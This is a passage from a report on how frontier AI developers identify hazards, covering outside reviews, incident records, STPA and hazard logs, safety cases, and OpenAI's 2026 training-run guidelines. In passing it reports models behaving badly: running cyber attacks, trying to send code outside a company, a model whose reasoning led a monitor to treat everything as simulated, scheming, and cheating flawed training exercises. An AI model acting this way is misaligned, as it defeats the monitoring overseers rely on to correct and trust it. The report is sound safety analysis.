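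### Outside reviews and the developers' replies

Besides comparing a risk list with incidents, outside reviewers can examine how the company made it, as SaferAI did in its December 2025 ratings, described at the start. OpenAI scored highest for risk identification, at 32%, and later disclosed the most serious of the 2026 incidents. Twelve companies are too few, and their disclosure habits too different, to show whether a better score means fewer unexpected incidents, so this does not discredit the ratings.

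In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Collman, Rogero and Brewer compare AI development to crossing a minefield. They say a framework should avoid the mines that people can detect, improve detection, and allow for mines that nobody can detect yet. They looked at five companies' frameworks, without scoring them, and found the last of these largely absent.

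Collman and colleagues' best example is Anthropic's policy of March 2025. In it, Anthropic undertook to make a compelling case that no unevaluated threat model posed substantial risk, but left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not yet understand persuasion well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that ignorance of a risk is no evidence that the risk is small. Their point is sound, although Anthropic and OpenAI have both replaced the policies reviewed. Collman and colleagues also believe that building superintelligence at the current level of understanding would most likely end in disaster, so no framework that allowed development to continue was likely to satisfy them.

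One proposal is that companies estimate the chance of failing to anticipate a dangerous capability. Incidents coded by type would allow a rough version of this estimate for harms in general. The Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next incident will be of a new type at about the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of incidents. With 50 incidents and 12 types that have occurred only once, the chance is 12/50, or 24%. This would be more informative than a promise that the list is complete, but it assumes that future incidents resemble past ones, which is doubtful when models change every few months, and it doesn't measure how severe the new type would be.

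Reviewers also differ in how much they can see. *Lessons from External Review* describes an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, on which six people each spent about a day a week for three months. Google DeepMind clarified the meaning of the case's main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft near the end, but had little other contact with the reviewers. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, much more access. METR has an initial eight weeks to investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, also published their own investigation of the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident. This kind of access lets outsiders correct a company's account of what went wrong, but it is less useful for finding a domain the company has never considered,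 because the investigation starts from an event both sides already know about.

Developers accept much of the criticism. Anthropic admits that its testing before release did not anticipate the incidents and that other gaps are likely. It denies that they show a new kind of misalignment, since it had reported milder forms of the same behaviour before. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyber attack and extra safeguards apply. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) stresses that the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. The evidence partly supports this defence. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers that ship with one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. However, one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because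 the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

OpenAI attributes its incidents to weak internal controls and to models that improved faster than it expected. In a statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, it concluded that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". That comes close to conceding the critics' point about unexpected paths. In Google's much shorter public reply, its vice president of security engineering told Axios that the company had contacted the organisations affected and worked with its testing partner on changes to the process.

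A more general reply is that no list can be complete before release. Sheahan (2026), of OpenAI, argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only when a model meets the full range of real use, and proposes using reasoning models to look for them in users' responses. In a post on long-running models, OpenAI reports that it paused one model's internal deployment after incidents and built new tests from the failures. Improving the model on those tests also made it behave more safely in use. This is a good reason to learn from incidents, but learning from them works only for harms that a company can survive and correct.

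### Catastrophes that have not happened

An incident record inevitably favours critics of short risk lists. Flattery, deleted files and misconfigured tests happen often enough to be recorded, and each one that a framework omitted counts against it. But a developer gets no credit for preparing for a biological attack that has never happened, because there is no incident to record.

The absence of an attack is also weak evidence of how likely one is. If the chance were 1% a year, the probability of three years without an attack would be 0.99³, or about 97%. At 10% a year, it would still be 0.9³, or about 73%. Three years without an attack therefore barely distinguish between the two rates, although the difference could decide whether expensive safeguards are worth having. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective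 measures and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

Near misses help a little. UK AISI reported that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert human rather than a technical barrier. Developers could also report attempts their safeguards stopped, including how many accounts they closed for seeking help with a pathogen and how far each user had got. A reviewer could then code those attempts the same way as the incidents, and some would probably count as anticipated.

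## Combining the methods in a safety case

Threat modelling and systematic hazard analysis tend to miss different things, so a developer could use each to check the other. Researchers were recommending a mixture of techniques before the companies had written their frameworks. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviewed ten techniques from other industries for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, and sorted them by the job they do:

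- **Identifying risks:** scenario analysis, fishbone diagrams (which sort the possible causes of a problem into branches) and risk taxonomies.
- **Analysing risks:** causal maps, the Delphi technique (in which experts revise their estimates after seeing other people's), cross-impact analysis, bow tie diagrams and STPA.
- **Evaluating risks:** checklists and risk matrices.

The ten techniques that Koessler and Schuett reviewed do not include HAZOP or FMEA. Koessler and Schuett classified STPA as a technique for analysis rather than identification. This is a little strict, since a full STPA derives its own hazards from a list of losses, but it fits how Mylius later used the method, on hazards already identified. A company that uses STPA this way still needs another way to find hazards. Koessler and Schuett also warned that the ten techniques would not be enough to assess catastrophic risks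 from AI.

### Three proposals and their steps

Three proposals from 2025 combine a search for new hazards with detailed work on known ones, but they do it in different orders.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos and colleagues, 2025) starts with known risks, which the developer collects from published research. The developer then adds open-ended red-teaming, in which testers probe a model for dangers without a fixed list of targets. For each danger, the developer builds a risk model and sets thresholds and safeguards. Campos and colleagues want developers to do much of this before the final training run, when changes are easier to make. Developers already employ red teams, so this is probably the easiest of the three methods to adopt. However, red-teaming needs a working model, and testers have no list of parts or functions by which to judge whether they have searched enough.

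*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) starts with the AI system. Analysts go through a taxonomy of the system's "aspects", such as its capabilities and knowledge, ask what hazards each could create, and trace how those hazards could lead to harm in society. They also work backwards from harms, as a threat modeller would. They then estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, record their assumptions, and combine the results in a report card. A reviewer can check the taxonomy for aspects that the analysts skipped. But its headings mostly describe the AI system, so analysts could still overlook hazards outside it, such as a gap in the moderators' weekend rota.

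Mylius starts with a threat model, which sets the scope of an STPA and supplies its hazards. The analyst turns each hazard into a constraint. For example, "the agent transmits sensitive data to external entities" becomes a rule that the agent must not do this. The analyst then uses STPA to find how people and software could violate the constraints, and the developer uses the results to revise its threat models. Mylius also suggests using the results to check the coverage of capability thresholds, tests and emergency procedures.

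The hospital assistant from the earlier fault tree shows how the three might differ. Its threat models covered criminals and an angry employee but not an accidental shutdown during routine maintenance.

| Proposal | Starting point | Source of new hazards | How it might find the accidental shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campos and colleagues | Known risks | Open-ended red-teaming | A tester asks for routine maintenance and the network goes down |
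| Wisakanto and colleagues | Aspects of the AI system | A taxonomy | An analyst asks what could follow from its power to change network settings |
| Mylius | A threat model | STPA's questions about each command | An analyst asks when changing the settings would be unsafe |

Under Mylius's approach, what the analyst finds depends on how the threat modeller words the hazard. If the hazard is "criminals use the assistant to shut down the network", the analyst will look for ways to stop criminals. If it is "the hospital has no network for a day", the same questions also lead the analyst to the maintenance accident. A developer could therefore get more from its existing threat models by leaving the attacker out of the hazard and adding them back when it looks for causes.

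Nobody has tested the three proposals against one another. Ziosi and colleagues describe the first two as adaptations of established practice in nuclear power and aviation, but that pedigree does not show how well the adaptations work. Their strengths are different enough that a developer could reasonably combine them:

1. Describe the product, including the staff and companies that help run it.
2. Go through its functions and ask what each could do wrong, without first looking at the company's threat models.
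3. Add the hazards from existing threat models, past incidents and any list that the law makes compulsory.
4. Use STPA and threat modelling together on the most serious hazards, and revise each in light of the other.
5. Let testers loose on the working product, and add whatever they find.

The second step comes before the third because people who have just read a list of catastrophes tend to think of similar ones. The EU's Code already requires both a compulsory list and an open search, so a signatory could use this procedure to meet those requirements.

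### What goes in the hazard log

All these searches need a common record, such as the hazard log described earlier. Feakins and colleagues note that a company may link the log to a tracking system that assigns someone to reduce each unacceptable risk.

For a safety case, the log's main value is traceability. Each hazard leads to a claim about how well the company controls it, the claim leads to a safeguard, and the safeguard leads to evidence that it works. For the chat assistant, four entries might look like this:

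| Hazard | Found by | Claim | Safeguard | Evidence | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User gets an out-of-date dose limit | STPA | Answers reflect a new limit within a day | Pharmacist checks notices daily and can suspend answers | Records of monthly drills | The pharmacist changes jobs |
| Overdose message gets no prompt referral | HAZOP | This happens to at most one message in 10,000 | Referral function with a separate backup | Tests on realistic messages | Engineers replace the model |
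| Amateur gets help growing a pathogen | Threat model | Staff close the account before the help is usable | Filter and account checks | Attempts by outside testers | Someone finds a new way round the filter |
| Assistant shuts down a hospital's network | Review of functions | It cannot reach such a network | No network permissions | Inspection of its permissions | The company sells it to hospitals with network tools |

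The last entry lists a hazard that cannot currently happen. If the company deleted the entry, the sales team could connect the assistant to a hospital's network two years later without anyone remembering that this was once a concern.

Writing the claim beside the evidence also makes it easier to see when the evidence is too weak. Suppose 100,000 overdose messages arrive each year, and the company decides that at most ten, or one in 10,000, may go without a prompt referral. Its engineers test 1,000 messages, and every one gets a prompt referral. A test with no failures in *n* attempts only supports, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3/*n*. For 1,000 messages that is 3 in 1,000, which would allow 300 missed messages a year. To support the claim, the engineers would need about 30,000 test messages without a failure, and the messages would have to resemble real ones.

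The company still has to justify the figure of ten. Feakins and colleagues consider setting such requirements one of the hardest problems for advanced AI, because the field lacks the regulations and standards that other industries derive them from. Carmakers, for instance, use "safety integrity levels", which specify how dependable a safeguard must be based on an assessment of the risk. Feakins and colleagues see a possible parallel in the levels that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use. The parallel is loose, because those levels mostly depend on what a model can do rather than on an estimate of risk.

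The links in a log can also be traced from a safeguard to the hazards that depend on it. Mylius's analysis links 12 of the 18 hazards to one unsafe command, in which the defending team delays shutting down the AI agent after it tries to send code outside the company. If the company later cut the team's weekend shifts, it could search the log to find the 12 hazards to reassess. Without the links, the safety case might continue to rely on a shutdown when nobody was on duty to order it.

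Feakins and colleagues think frontier developers are in some ways well placed to keep hazard logs because they already publish test results, articles on safety concerns and system cards, which describe a model's risks and safeguards at release. These would fill many of a log's evidence cells. But unlike a system card, a log stays open between releases and includes unsolved problems. Some entries would help attackers, so a company could reasonably give reviewers the full log and publish only a summary.

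### The York example

The example safety case by Feakins and colleagues uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which represents an argument as a tree with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. By 2014, safety cases for about three-quarters of British military aircraft used GSN.

The top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and the two hazardous events, CBRN capabilities and deceptive alignment, come below it. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and after deployment, with evidence for each. A marker on some claims shows that the writers must justify their confidence in them.

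A shorter example in the same paper shows the reasoning that should come before the diagram. A model learns about dangerous weapons from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove everything relevant. The developer therefore trains the model on human ratings to refuse dangerous requests. The model still answers some of them, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

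This is better than a safety case that reports only tests on a finished model. A reviewer can see what the developer tried first and why it was not enough, and can ask who accepted the remaining risk. The division into stages also prompts a developer to consider its training data, which it cannot change by testing the model before release.

The evidence is only illustrative, because it comes from published research by different organisations rather than from one real system. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, as an implicit argument that deliberative alignment can cut the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Those percentages come from tests designed to reveal covert behaviour, so a developer would still have to argue that the model behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test. The log should record that as a separate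 claim.

The larger gap is at the top of the tree. Both hazardous events come from existing AI research, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that they are two of many. The conclusion therefore also needs the claim that the developer has looked for other hazardous events and dealt with any that matter. The example improves how developers argue about known hazards, but it includes no such search and does not show developers how to derive the list of hazards.

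A rough calculation shows how much the missing claim could matter. Suppose a reviewer is 99% confident that the developer controls each of the two events, and 80% confident that the list omits nothing serious. If these judgements are independent, the reviewer's confidence in the whole argument is:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80 ≈ 78%

Raising the first two figures to 99.9% would bring the total to only about 80%. A better search that raised the third figure to 90% would bring the total to 88%. The developer might therefore gain more from another week looking for hazards than from another month testing safeguards against the two it has already identified.

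Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about risk instead. The worry is reasonable, since someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe has little reason to look for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. A hazard log strengthens that answer, provided the people keeping it can leave an entry open without having to argue it away. Systematic hazard analysis is also useful to a company that never writes a high-assurance safety case. As Mylius points out, the causes found by STPA would improve an ordinary risk assessment.

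### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases that cover training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

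The timing partly answers the York researchers' complaint that AI safety cases consider only the finished model. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 卜 reports that the guidelines also give other people the power to challenge a case. A colleague must look for flaws in the argument and independently estimate the risk in a "dissent report", and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. OpenAI is still putting these measures into practice and expects to change them.

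The guidelines appear much less developed on finding hazards. As 卜 describes them, the technical part covers three kinds of safeguard:

- training that discourages misaligned behaviour, including repairs to flawed exercises that let a model score well by cheating
- secure sandboxes, which testers continually try to break
- monitoring that catches known types of misalignment, with an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

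A team that starts from this list will ask whether each safeguard works, but has less reason to ask what else could go wrong during training. Monitoring for known types of misalignment requires that someone has already found those types. Red-teaming, the dissent report and incident investigations could all reveal new hazards, but 卜's account includes no method for examining the training system part by part. The dissent report comes closest to an open-ended search for hazards, but its quality will depend on what one colleague happens to think of.

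STPA could give that colleague a starting point. It involves asking when failing to give a command would be unsafe. One command in the system is the automatic pause, which takes effect when nobody acknowledges an alert. A tired engineer might acknowledge an alert at three in the morning, intending to investigate after some sleep, and the run would continue even though the rule had worked as written. OpenAI may well have another safeguard for this, but raising the question in a dissent report would make the training team name it.

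### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer, whether a regulator, an auditor or the author of a dissent report, cannot repeat the developer's whole analysis. The reviewer can still ask for the hazard log, the system description and answers to five questions:

1. **What did the developer search?** The answer should name the product, its users, the staff and suppliers involved, and the stages of its life. Mylius's demonstration, for instance, covered the deployed agent but not the work of the attacking and defending teams beforehand. OpenAI's Governance Framework covers models the company has released, but internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets round oversight.
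2. **By what method?** "Expert workshops" is not enough unless the developer can show what the experts went through. The reviewer should pick a few functions at random and ask to see the hazards recorded for each, including any that the team considered trivial.
3. **What did it exclude, and why?** Each exclusion needs a reason that somebody could later find to be false, such as "the assistant has no network permissions". If the reason is that the developer cannot measure the risk, the reviewer should ask what precautions it takes instead.
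4. **Who could add a hazard?** Customer support staff, contractors and outside users often see problems before the safety team does. The reviewer should ask for an example of a hazard that one of them added, and for one that managers did not want on the list.
5. **What triggers a new search?** A new model, tool, supplier or type of customer should all do so, as should an incident that the log did not anticipate, such as the failures in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that led the company to pause an internal model. The September guidelines call for a plan to pause training if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case. The reviewer should check that somebody has to search for related hazards before the work resumes, as well as fix the one that caused the pause.
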